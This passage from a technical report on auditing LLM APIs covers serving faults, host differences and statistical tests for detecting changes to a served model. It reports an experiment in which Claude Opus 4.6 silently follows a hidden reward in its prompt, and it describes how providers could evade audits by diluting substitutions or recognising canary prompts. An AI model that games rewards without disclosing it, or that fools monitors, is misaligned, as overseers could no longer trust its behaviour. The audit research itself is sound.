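The interval is approximate because three graders are too few to estimate precisely how much graders differ. But readers can use the counts for each prompt to check the calculation or do their own. For example, a provider that objects to 20 of the prompts can remove them and recalculate the rate without sending another request.

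## Whether the system behind a model name stays the same

Auditors choose sample sizes and calculate error bars on the assumption that every reply came from the same system. If the provider changes the system halfway through an audit, the replies come from a mixture of two systems, and collecting 10,000 replies instead of 1,000 only measures that mixture more precisely. Some researchers therefore distrust results from commercial APIs, however large the sample. Others are confident that the leading companies don't secretly replace the models they sell. Both groups can be right, because a provider can keep the same model weights while changing other parts of the system.

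### What providers promise

In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere that "drift could happen". The software developer Willison reposted the comment.

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic now promises only that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID." Each ID stands for one snapshot, and any new version gets a new ID. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic tells customers who notice an unexpected difference on a previously stable ID that such a change is the most likely cause.

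Anthropic lists "configuration" among the things that stay the same and sampling logic among the things that can change, but doesn't define either. Auditors of locked models therefore can't tell whether the promise covers the fixed temperature.

Model names can also mislead. The ID claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date but always refers to the same snapshot. The similar name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, so it isn't guaranteed to keep referring to the same one. To be sure of testing the same weights, an auditor has to request claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929.

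OpenAI intends the model behind the name chat-latest to change. It introduced the name on May 5, 2026, and had announced five updates to the model by November 24. Until June, OpenAI described the name as pointing to ChatGPT's "Instant" model, and since August it has described it as pointing to the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying users. A finding about chat-latest is therefore hard to interpret without a date. In January, OpenAI moved several audio and video model names to newer snapshots, and customers who wanted the old ones had to request them by date. Google's rerouting of Gemini 3.5 Flash requests had a similar effect.

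Some of OpenAI's announcements describe changes to the system around the model. On February 3, 2026, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and told customers that the weights had not changed. In March it fixed a small fault in how GPT-5.4 processed images. A worse image fault affected GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on September 22. OpenAI fixed it three days later and recommended that customers rerun any evaluations involving images. An auditor who tested GPT-6 Sol on images before the fix would have reported real results, but for a version of the system that is no longer in use.

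Even a change to storage could affect a model's answers. On May 29, OpenAI began storing prompt computations for 24 hours by default for most customers, instead of holding them only in memory. Reusing these computations can change a model's answer, so under the new default, a model might respond slightly differently to a prompt repeated the next day. Auditors can find changes like this in OpenAI's dated list, but only if OpenAI recognised and announced them.

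### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

The best-documented case of a system changing behind a model name is Claude. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in how Anthropic served the model, none of which involved a change to the weights.

| Fault | Dates | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, with the last repairs finished by September 18 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% at the peak on August 31 |
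| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code |
| Faulty token selection | Late August to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | The most likely token sometimes disappeared before the draw |

The token-selection fault is the most relevant to sampling. Google's TPU chips did some of the arithmetic with 16 bits and some with 32, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable, and Anthropic's software could drop the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related fault at temperature 0. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in the shortcut its software used to find the most likely tokens. The shortcut was supposed to make mistakes only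 among unlikely tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

In the earlier example with token probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, losing the first token would raise the second to 73%. If the lost token were the first word of a refusal, a model could start helping with a request it normally refuses. Whether the fault occurred depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

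The repair also changed the sampling. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and warned that results could differ slightly near the top-p cutoff. It suggested that customers might want to adjust top-p, which users of its locked models can no longer do.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic understood them. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change that day, which had sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic admitted, according to The Decoder, that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.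 In *Model output quality* (2025), it thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate them.

An audit during those weeks could have given a different answer depending on the date. Suppose, for illustration, that the wrong servers gave bad medical advice in 20% of replies and the right ones in 5%. Given Anthropic's figures for the share of requests sent to the wrong servers, an auditor would have measured a rate of about 5.1% in mid-August and about 7.4% at the peak on August 31.

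The routing fault's reach also varied by platform. At its worst, it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its follow-up messages tended to go there too. Ten follow-up questions in one conversation would therefore have been much weaker evidence than ten questions in separate conversations.

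Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. But an accidental fault distorts an audit as much as a deliberate change would. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions an earlier fault that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

In 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problem to three product changes between March and April, each of which reached different users at different times. The API and the model weights were unaffected. An auditor using the API would therefore have missed the decline, and one using Claude Code might have blamed the model.

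### One open model on several hosts

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so the same name can refer to many served systems at once. This undermined part of a NeurIPS 2025 paper. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and two other open models often lapsed into nonsense words and stray foreign characters while they reasoned, then gave coherent answers. When Jose cut the reasoning off where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%. The models seemed to be using text that people couldn't read, which would make it much harder to catch a dangerous plan by monitoring a model's reasoning.

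The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and recognised the nonsense as something that badly configured servers produce (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, 2026). Jose had reached R1 through OpenRouter, which sent all the requests in the main R1 experiment to a host called Targon. Nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three replies to each, but used a host called Novita. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

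| Result | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (re-test) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No reply from Novita scored above 5. In Jose's data, 60 replies, about a fifth of the total, scored 7 or more.

Legibility alone wouldn't show which host was at fault, since Novita might have been serving an altered model that happened to write more clearly. That's unlikely, because Novita's copy also gave more correct answers. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This probably exaggerates the gap, because nostalgebraist picked those questions for Targon's bad results, but the difference across all the questions doesn't have this problem. There was no official version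 to compare with, because DeepSeek had stopped offering R1 on its own API.

Users could not have predicted the difference from the hosts' labels. Hosts often use *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and can damage the model. Jose remembered seeing legible reasoning from some hosts, but had set those hosts aside because they were labelled as serving a quantized model. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both Targon and Novita served R1 at the same 8-bit precision, so something else in the set-up must have made the difference.

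Jose found the re-test "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose wrote that it would have been better to test each host's accuracy first than to trust the labels. Jose still defends part of the work, including the evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and thinks the results for QwQ, a model from Alibaba, may depend less on the host. The re-test also doesn't rule out that illegible reasoning helps a model, but less than legible reasoning does. Collecting more replies from Targon would not have exposed the error, because it would only have measured Targon's version of R1 more precisely.

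Large companies' hosting services can differ too. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.3 points lower on Amazon Bedrock than on the leading host in a test of science questions. A different host led on each of three benchmarks, and later measurements showed higher scores. Some differences remain even when running the model independently. In Durner's security tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, results sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two combinations of graphics chip and software.

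Services like OpenRouter make the problem worse by choosing a host for each request. In two runs of an experiment on QwQ with the same configuration, a host called Nebius received 90% of the requests in one run and only 15% in the other. Customers can remove this source of variation by naming a single host in the request. Paying more does not guarantee the model's original precision. For Llama 3.3 70B, the most expensive option on OpenRouter was quantized to 8 bits, while a cheaper one kept the original 16.

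In July 2026, a researcher warned colleagues that 31 of 32 research codebases used OpenRouter unsafely, mostly because they didn't fix the host. Critics objected that Claude had done most of the review, that people had only spot-checked it, and that the supposed AI safety codebases included a mathematics benchmark. An accompanying rating of hosts also marked Anthropic down for lacking a written promise about its weights, though its documentation contains one. These are good reasons to ignore the 31-of-32 figure, but even the sharpest critic agreed that researchers should fix the host, and the R1 case supports that advice independently of the survey.

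### An experiment that the public API didn't reproduce

Anthropic has reported a result that outsiders might not be able to reproduce. In 2026, its researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without any other instructions, the model always gave an odd number. When they added a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward in its reply. The researchers were studying whether a model can take account of how it will be graded without saying so.

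They warned that the result depended on specific sampling parameters and appeared not to be replicable on the public API. It also changed with small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward, and with the rounding differences that affect greedy decoding. They described the set-up as a toy example that doesn't produce robust behaviour. So the result is evidence of what Opus 4.6 can do under certain conditions, but not of how often customers will see that behaviour.

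An outside researcher tried a version of the prompt on several services. The model always gave a correct, odd answer on Amazon Bedrock but did so only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's service. Google Cloud's service behaved more like Anthropic's. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck even in a small test, because a system that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row. The researcher didn't consider the difference important in practice, and a single fragile prompt is weak evidence of how the services compare on other tasks.

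A second researcher reproduced the finding and also found that some replies contained stray words such as "pigeons" before the number when requests reached Anthropic through OpenRouter. The same requests sent directly to Anthropic didn't produce them. One guess was that the services use different chips, and that OpenRouter's requests kept going to the same group of servers, but nobody outside the companies could confirm this. Anthropic may not be able to investigate every case itself. According to its *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, AWS manages the Bedrock infrastructure and Anthropic's staff have no access to it.

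The critic of the OpenRouter survey had offered to bet $100 to $1 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon wouldn't degrade or replace a model, apart from unexpected problems. When confronted with the stray words, the critic said the bet was about deliberate, unannounced changes, but accepted that the reason for a decline makes no difference to the user. The reason doesn't change an auditor's data either, but an auditor needs to know it before accusing the company of deception.

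If a similar discrepancy appeared on a Claude model with locked settings, an outsider couldn't change the temperature to see whether sampling explained it.

### Refusals and replies from another model

A dataset can mix the behavior of two models even when nothing changes during the audit. Claude Opus 5.5 has an existing safety classifier for cybersecurity and a new one for biology, and either can decline a request. When one does, the API returns HTTP 200, the code for success, with a "refusal" label and the policy area. A script that checks only for error codes will treat this as an ordinary reply. The auditor may then attribute the classifier's caution to the model, or count an empty reply as a wrong answer.

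Customers can also turn on *fallback*, which sends a declined request to another model. Anthropic's automatic version, still in beta, picks the model Anthropic recommends for that type of request. Fallback is helpful in a product but can confuse an audit.

Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 biology questions to find out how often Opus 5.5 gives wrong answers. The classifier declines 300. Opus 5.5 answers the other 700 and gets 2% wrong, while the fallback model gets 10% of the declined questions wrong:

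```
Opus 5.5:         700 × 2%   =  14 wrong answers
fallback model:   300 × 10%  =  30 wrong answers
whole dataset:    44 / 1,000 =  4.4%
```

The 4.4% error rate is correct for an app with fallback turned on, but it is more than double the error rate of the replies Opus 5.5 wrote. If Anthropic made the classifier strict enough to decline 500 questions, and both models' error rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 6%. An auditor might conclude that the model had become less accurate, even though neither model's weights had changed.

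When a fallback model takes over a conversation from Opus 5.5, it may not have the reasoning behind the earlier turns. Most other models can't read Opus 5.5's reasoning, so the API drops it, and the request still succeeds. The fallback model may therefore behave differently than it would have if it had handled the whole conversation.

The simplest solution is to leave fallback off and count refusals separately. An auditor studying a product that uses fallback should keep it on, but record which model wrote each reply. Agents on GPT-6 Astra can have a similar problem, because OpenAI checks some of their work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. The stopped runs are probably the ones a safety auditor most wants to see, so leaving them out could make the model look safer than it is.

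### Why a larger sample doesn't help, and interleaving does

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a warning in the system prompt reduces dangerous advice. The auditor runs the baseline on Monday and adds the warning on Tuesday. The warning has no effect, but overnight the provider updates a classifier, which lowers the rate of dangerous advice from 10% to 6%. The auditor measures:

```
measured difference = effect of the warning + change in the system + sampling error
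                    = 0 points − 4 points + sampling error
```

Only the sampling error shrinks as the number of replies grows. With 200 replies a day, a typical 95% interval for the reduction would run from about −1.3 to 9.3 points, and the auditor would rightly call the result inconclusive. With 10,000 replies a day, it would run from about 3.2 to 4.8 points, and the auditor would be confident that the warning works, even though the classifier update caused the reduction.

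Interleaving solves this by running both conditions over the same period. For each prompt, the auditor sends one request with the warning and one without it, close together and in random order. If half of the pairs run on Monday and half on Tuesday, both conditions have an average rate of 8%, and the expected difference is zero. The auditor doesn't need to know that the provider changed anything.

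The order has to be random because a fixed order can itself create a difference between the conditions. For example, if the baseline always goes first, the second request may be more likely to reuse stored computations. Both conditions should also use the same accounts and the same host, in separate conversations. Each batch job should contain both baseline and warning requests, since the provider decides when each job runs and separating them would bring back the original problem. If the grader is also a commercial model, it can change too, so it should receive the replies in mixed order.

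Spreading the pairs over several days also lets the auditor calculate the difference for each day and see how stable the effect is. If the warning cuts dangerous advice by five points on Monday and has no effect on Tuesday, reporting only the average of 2.5 points would hide the change that the daily results show.

Interleaving protects comparisons, but it doesn't make a behaviour rate more stable. The 8% in the example is the average of Monday's 10% and Tuesday's 6%, and no customer used a system with that rate. An auditor who reports a rate should therefore give its dates and, where there are enough replies, break it down by day.

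Comparing two providers is harder still. If an auditor alternates between Claude and Gemini, and Google changes a classifier partway through, only the Gemini replies are affected. Interleaving keeps the prompts, grader and dates the same for both models, but it can't cancel a change to one of them. To tell whether the change caused a gap between the models, the auditor needs results on the same prompts from before and after the change.

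## Whether an outsider can detect a change

Interleaving protects a comparison from changes the auditor never notices, but an auditor who reports a behaviour rate has to notice them because a change can make the rate out of date. Researchers disagree about whether the text of the replies is enough to detect a change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, could often detect an altered model from 250 short replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. Both can be right, because a provider that wants to cheat can study the auditor's tests, while a routing fault affects the auditor's prompts as much as anyone else's.

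An auditor who sent the same prompts in October and December can use a *two-sample test* to check whether both batches of replies could have come from the same distribution. A small p-value is evidence that the served system changed, but a large one may only mean that the batches were too small. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied such a test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller serves the model it claims to.

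### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues asked each model to continue each of 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They collected an average of ten replies per fragment from each of the two systems they were comparing.

Replies of that length rarely repeat exactly, so counting identical ones would reveal little. Instead, the test takes two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines these similarities into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

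```
distance = average similarity within batch A
         + average similarity within batch B
         − 2 × average similarity between A and B
```

If two October replies match at 20% of positions on average, two December replies at 24%, and an October and a December reply at 19%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.19, or 0.06. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

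To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.06, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two batches and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If eight of 1,000 shuffles give 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.8%.

In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations were watermarks and several levels of quantization. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also detect a model that had been trained briefly on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

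Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed, but the team says it shared nothing with any provider before publication.

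A difference between two endpoints doesn't necessarily mean that performance has deteriorated. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

The test works under locked settings because it needs only two batches of text generated with the same settings. An auditor has no reference weights for Claude or Gemini but can use an earlier batch from the same API as the reference, in which case the test detects only changes since that batch. An auditor who had collected a first batch from Claude Sonnet 4 during the routing fault of August 2025 would have recorded the fault as normal, and might have reported a problem when Anthropic fixed it.

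### Diluted changes and copies of the model

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat tests like this one. Trained text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a model's replies from those of a quantized version. Asking a model its name was no more reliable, because a line in the system prompt could make it give the name of another company's model.

Mixing in replies from another model was the most effective trick. When only 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit version of a Llama model, the power of Gao and colleagues' test fell to about 5%, its false-alarm rate. Power falls this steeply because the distance the test measures is proportional to the square of the share of substituted replies, so 20% substitution leaves 4% of the distance's full value.

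*API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results from a test that detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests and stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints. But the test scores the replies on the auditor's own hardware, so it works only with models the auditor can run.

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has the same requirement. For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model. The local copy scores all 101 replies by how unexpected their tokens are. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten API replies should rank in the most unexpected tenth, so 30 would indicate some difference between the API and the local copy.

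The prompts can be ordinary user questions, each sent once, so a provider would struggle to recognise the test. The test usually had more statistical power than Gao and colleagues' test, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Zhu and colleagues also found a misleading result from Gao and colleagues' test, which always flagged one host's copy of Mistral 7B. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the copy 21% of the time. Auditors who compare text therefore need to check for formatting differences before they accuse a host of swapping models.

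### Cheap tests that depend on a withdrawn control

The cheapest monitoring uses log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token of output and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly because of rounding, so the test compares averages over many requests. It could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

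One team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Its method requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter returned. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them, so an auditor can't use the method on it.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without log-probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature 0, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the prompt then produces only one. With five such prompts and three replies to each, hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year.

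If a provider fixes the temperature at 1.0, an auditor needs far more replies to detect a small change than at a temperature near zero. Suppose two tokens each have a 50% chance of coming next, and an update raises one token's score by 0.05. At temperature 0.01, that token's probability rises to 99.3%, which a few replies would reveal. At temperature 1.0, it rises only to 51.2%, and by the usual power formula, detecting that takes about 25,000 replies from before the update and as many from after it.

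### Fingerprints from simple choices

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheap test that still works. The auditor asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options much more often than others, and which ones they favour differs from model to model. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each of five questions from a trusted endpoint, then 50 answers to each from the endpoint under test.

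A chi-squared test compares the two sets of answers to each question. If a model chose blue in 620 of 1,000 reference answers but only 20 of 50 new ones, chance would produce so large a gap about once in 500 tests. The five p-values then go into one formula:

```
T = average of tan( π × (0.5 − p_j) )
combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π
```

A very small p-value contributes a very large term, so one informative question still gives a small combined p-value when the other four are uninformative. For example, a p-value of 0.0019 and four of 0.5 combine to 0.0095.

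Miao and colleagues ran the test on every pairing of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test was correct in more than 99.5% of audits, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Collecting the reference answers cost at most $0.96 per model.

Those figures are for swapping one whole model for another, which is easier to detect than a slight alteration. Miao and colleagues also turned thinking off or set it as low as possible, so the test could miss a fault that appears only at high thinking effort. Changes to a model's configuration also sometimes triggered a rejection, which is unhelpful for checking a reseller's honesty but useful to an auditor monitoring the whole served system.

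### Identifying a model from its counting errors

The letter-counting limits described earlier are another fingerprint, because repeated scans give similar limits even without temperature control. For each of the nine locked models, the limits had a standard deviation of at most 6%. When Dai and Fan rescanned Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0, its five limits had a standard deviation of 7.2%, so setting the temperature to 0 hadn't made the measurement steadier.

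They then used the limit, together with the exact wrong answers around it, to check a reseller. They asked 210 questions under each of eight Claude names, three GPT names and two Grok names. All eight Claude names had limits of 460 to 480 letters and gave the same answers at almost every length, although the limits of the genuine models range from 92 to 622. The GPT and Grok names had limits of 44 to 46, and their answers matched those of one small OpenAI model.

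The operator, who had set up the routing, later confirmed both findings. An Opus-class model running inside a coding agent's harness was answering for every Claude name, and the small OpenAI model was answering for the rest. This confirmation is strong evidence that text can identify a model.

Counting is less useful for detecting small changes because the limits vary more when scans start from shorter lengths. If an auditor compares one such scan from before a suspected update with one from after it, the limit would have to shift by about 14% on Claude Sonnet 5, or 33% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

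| Method | What the auditor needs | Works on a closed model with locked settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between batches (Gao and colleagues) | Text from both systems or both dates | Yes, against an earlier batch |
| Rank among local replies (Zhu and colleagues) | A copy of the model with matching settings | No |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Log-probabilities | No, unless the provider returns them |
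| Tied first tokens (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Text at a temperature near 0 | Barely |
| Simple choices (Miao and colleagues) | Text and a trusted reference | Yes |
| Counting limit and errors (Dai and Fan) | Text and an earlier scan | Yes, for large differences |

### Tests that can run after every reply

A monitoring test has to keep its false-alarm risk low despite repeated checking. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, solve this problem for a different kind of audit, which checks per-token billing. The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might write "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens, while the provider splits the words further and bills for seven.

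For each reply, the auditor subtracts the number of tokens the model would use on average for that text from the number the provider reported. If the provider is honest, these differences average zero. The auditor then treats them as a series of bets:

```
M_0 = 1
M_i = M_(i−1) × (1 + λ × E_i)
raise the alarm when M_i > 1/α
```

E_i is the difference for reply i, λ is the size of the bet, M is the auditor's imaginary wealth, and α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. With α at 5%, the auditor can therefore check after every reply indefinitely with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm. In the experiments, the test detected overcharging within about 70 replies.

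Artola Velasco and colleagues need the model's next-token probabilities to calculate the average length, so the billing audit itself doesn't work on locked models. The betting method needs only a quantity that averages zero when nothing has changed. For a behaviour with a known rate of 10%, E can be 0.9 when a reply shows it and −0.1 when it doesn't. An auditor worried about a doubling to 20% would set λ to 10/9:

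```
reply shows the behaviour:    multiply M by 2
reply doesn't show it:        multiply M by 8/9
raise the alarm when M passes 20
```

If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after about 75 replies on average. To detect a fall in the rate, the auditor can run a second account that bets on a decrease.

If the rate was 12% all along but the auditor assumed a baseline of 10%, the bets favour the auditor and the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Using the upper end of the baseline's confidence interval is safer.

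The test also reacts more slowly after a long period without change. After 500 replies at the old rate, M would typically have shrunk to about one hundred-millionth, and detecting a doubling of the rate would then take almost 500 more replies. The usual remedy is to reset M to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, so the auditor sets a higher threshold. With a threshold of 5,000, false alarms are at least 5,000 replies apart on average, and detecting a doubling takes about 200 replies.

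### A weekly canary set

A canary set is a fixed group of prompts that the auditor re-runs at intervals. Because the prompts stay the same, only the within-prompt variance matters.

An auditor could use prompts from the dosing example, with a behaviour rate of 20% and a within-prompt variance of 0.10. The first four weeks serve as the baseline. Checking every week at the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms a year. A level of 0.1% keeps the risk of any false alarm in a year to about 5% and sets the alarm threshold at 3.29 standard errors from the baseline. The table uses the earlier estimate of 6.7 cents per reply for Claude Opus 5.5.

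| Replies per week | Alarm if the rate moves by | Shift with an 80% chance of detection in one week | Cost per week | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.6 points | 14.6 points | $7 | $350 |
| 400 | 5.8 points | 7.3 points | $27 | $1,400 |
| 1,600 | 2.9 points | 3.7 points | $107 | $5,600 |

With 400 replies, the auditor would probably notice a rise from 20% to 28% within a week but would probably miss a rise to 23%. A lasting shift has more chances to trigger the alarm, and pooling several weeks of replies makes smaller shifts detectable.

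Rare behaviours are much harder to monitor. A behaviour with a 1% rate appears about four times in 400 replies. To keep the same false-alarm risk, the auditor has to wait for 12 occurrences in a week, which becomes likely only once the rate has almost quadrupled.

These thresholds assume that sampling is the only source of variation in a quiet period, but real endpoints may fluctuate more. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues set the threshold from each endpoint's own history and reported a change only when the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. An auditor of text can also use the endpoint's history. If the weekly rate varied by 3 points during the baseline, when sampling error alone would produce 1.6, the alarm threshold should be based on the 3 points.

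The most sensitive canaries are prompts on which the model's replies are about evenly split. A change that moves one prompt's refusal rate from 50% to 62% might move another's from 1% to only 1.6%. Spreading the replies over several prompts also helps. In the study of tied tokens, five prompts with ten replies each detected changes better than one prompt with 50. But an auditor who cares about dangerous advice should include some prompts that the model has always refused, because replies to a question about colours reveal little about safety.

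When a test indicates a change, the auditor should first have the grader re-score some of the stored baseline replies. If those scores have moved, the grader has changed. Otherwise, the auditor can re-run the whole set of prompts the next day before announcing a change.

### Checking whether a setting does anything

A small two-sample test can show whether an interface, such as Gemini 4's, applies a temperature or ignores it. The auditor needs a prompt that the model answers in varied ways by default, such as a request to choose one of five colours. The auditor sends this prompt 20 times with temperature 0 and 20 times with temperature 1.0, in random order.

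If the model picks blue 60% of the time, setting the temperature to 0 should make it pick blue nearly every time. If the interface ignores the setting, the chance of 20 blues in a row is about 1 in 27,000. Getting 20 blues out of 20 at temperature 0 and 12 out of 20 at temperature 1.0 would therefore be good evidence that the setting works.

Mixed answers at both temperatures are harder to interpret, because two colours may be almost equally likely, or rounding differences may change the model's reasoning and therefore its choice. Using several prompts with a clear favourite answer, at the lowest reasoning effort, makes these explanations less likely. Checking whether long replies repeat exactly is a poor test, since they often differ even under greedy decoding.

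The same design works for a seed if the auditor compares 20 replies that share a seed with 20 that don't. For top-p, the auditor can request 0.5 and look for answers that this setting should have removed. If the interface ignored the setting, an answer with a 10% probability would appear at least once in 50 replies 99.5% of the time.

Reasoning effort is harder to check, because the customer sees only the provider's count of hidden tokens. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit it without a trusted reference. A simpler check is to compare accuracy on hard problems at low and high effort. If accuracy doesn't rise, the provider may not be applying the higher setting, or more thinking may not help on those problems.

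### What an alarm leaves open

Detecting a change doesn't reveal its cause, because new weights, a stricter classifier, a different chip and a changed temperature can all alter the text. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about changes found by tracking log-probabilities, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

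A small p-value doesn't show that a change is important. A very sensitive test can detect one extra step of training that no customer would notice. Before withdrawing or revising a finding, the auditor has to rerun the prompts behind it.

A canary set that shows no change is weaker evidence than one that shows a change, because the set may not include the prompts affected. For example, a provider could tighten its biology classifier without affecting any prompt about drugs or voting. Tests that check only the first token can also miss changes that appear later, such as a setting that makes replies shorter.

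A provider could also recognise the canaries, especially if the same prompts arrive every Monday from one account, and send them to the original model while everyone else gets a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. Auditors can make it harder by varying the time and the account, mixing the canaries with ordinary questions, and keeping a reserve of prompts that they send only occasionally. If the answers to the regular canaries stay steady while the answers to the reserve prompts shift, the auditor has reason to suspect evasion. These measures would not catch a provider that cheated only on unusual requests.

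### Remedies that need the provider's help

**Public change logs** are the easiest remedy to provide and the only one that gives the cause of a change. The tied-token study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public log explained one of these changes. The host had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter one. Two other changes may have had a similar explanation. But a log would not have revealed the Claude faults of 2025 while they were happening, because Anthropic hadn't yet identified them.

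In 2023, OpenAI began attaching a **configuration fingerprint**, a short code, to replies. Under locked settings, such codes would be more useful if they also covered the temperature, the safety classifiers and any hidden instructions. The provider assigns the code, so an auditor has to trust that it is accurate. Canary prompts offer a partial check, because if the replies to them clearly shift while the code stays the same, the code must leave something out.

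Signed records would help with disputes about a single reply. The provider would calculate a digest of the prompt, the reply, the model ID, the settings and the time, and sign it with a private key. Anyone could then verify that the provider had issued that reply. A family with a transcript in which a model recommended a fatal dose would no longer have to rely on the provider to search its logs. The signature wouldn't prove that the named model wrote the reply, since a dishonest provider could sign a false model ID.

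**Hardware attestation** addresses that weakness. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor, which measures the loaded software and weights and signs the measurement with a key from the chip's manufacturer. An auditor could check that the measurement was the same in October and December without seeing the weights. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on one chip, it handled 64 simultaneous requests with less than 3% loss of throughput. The first token took 16% longer to arrive.

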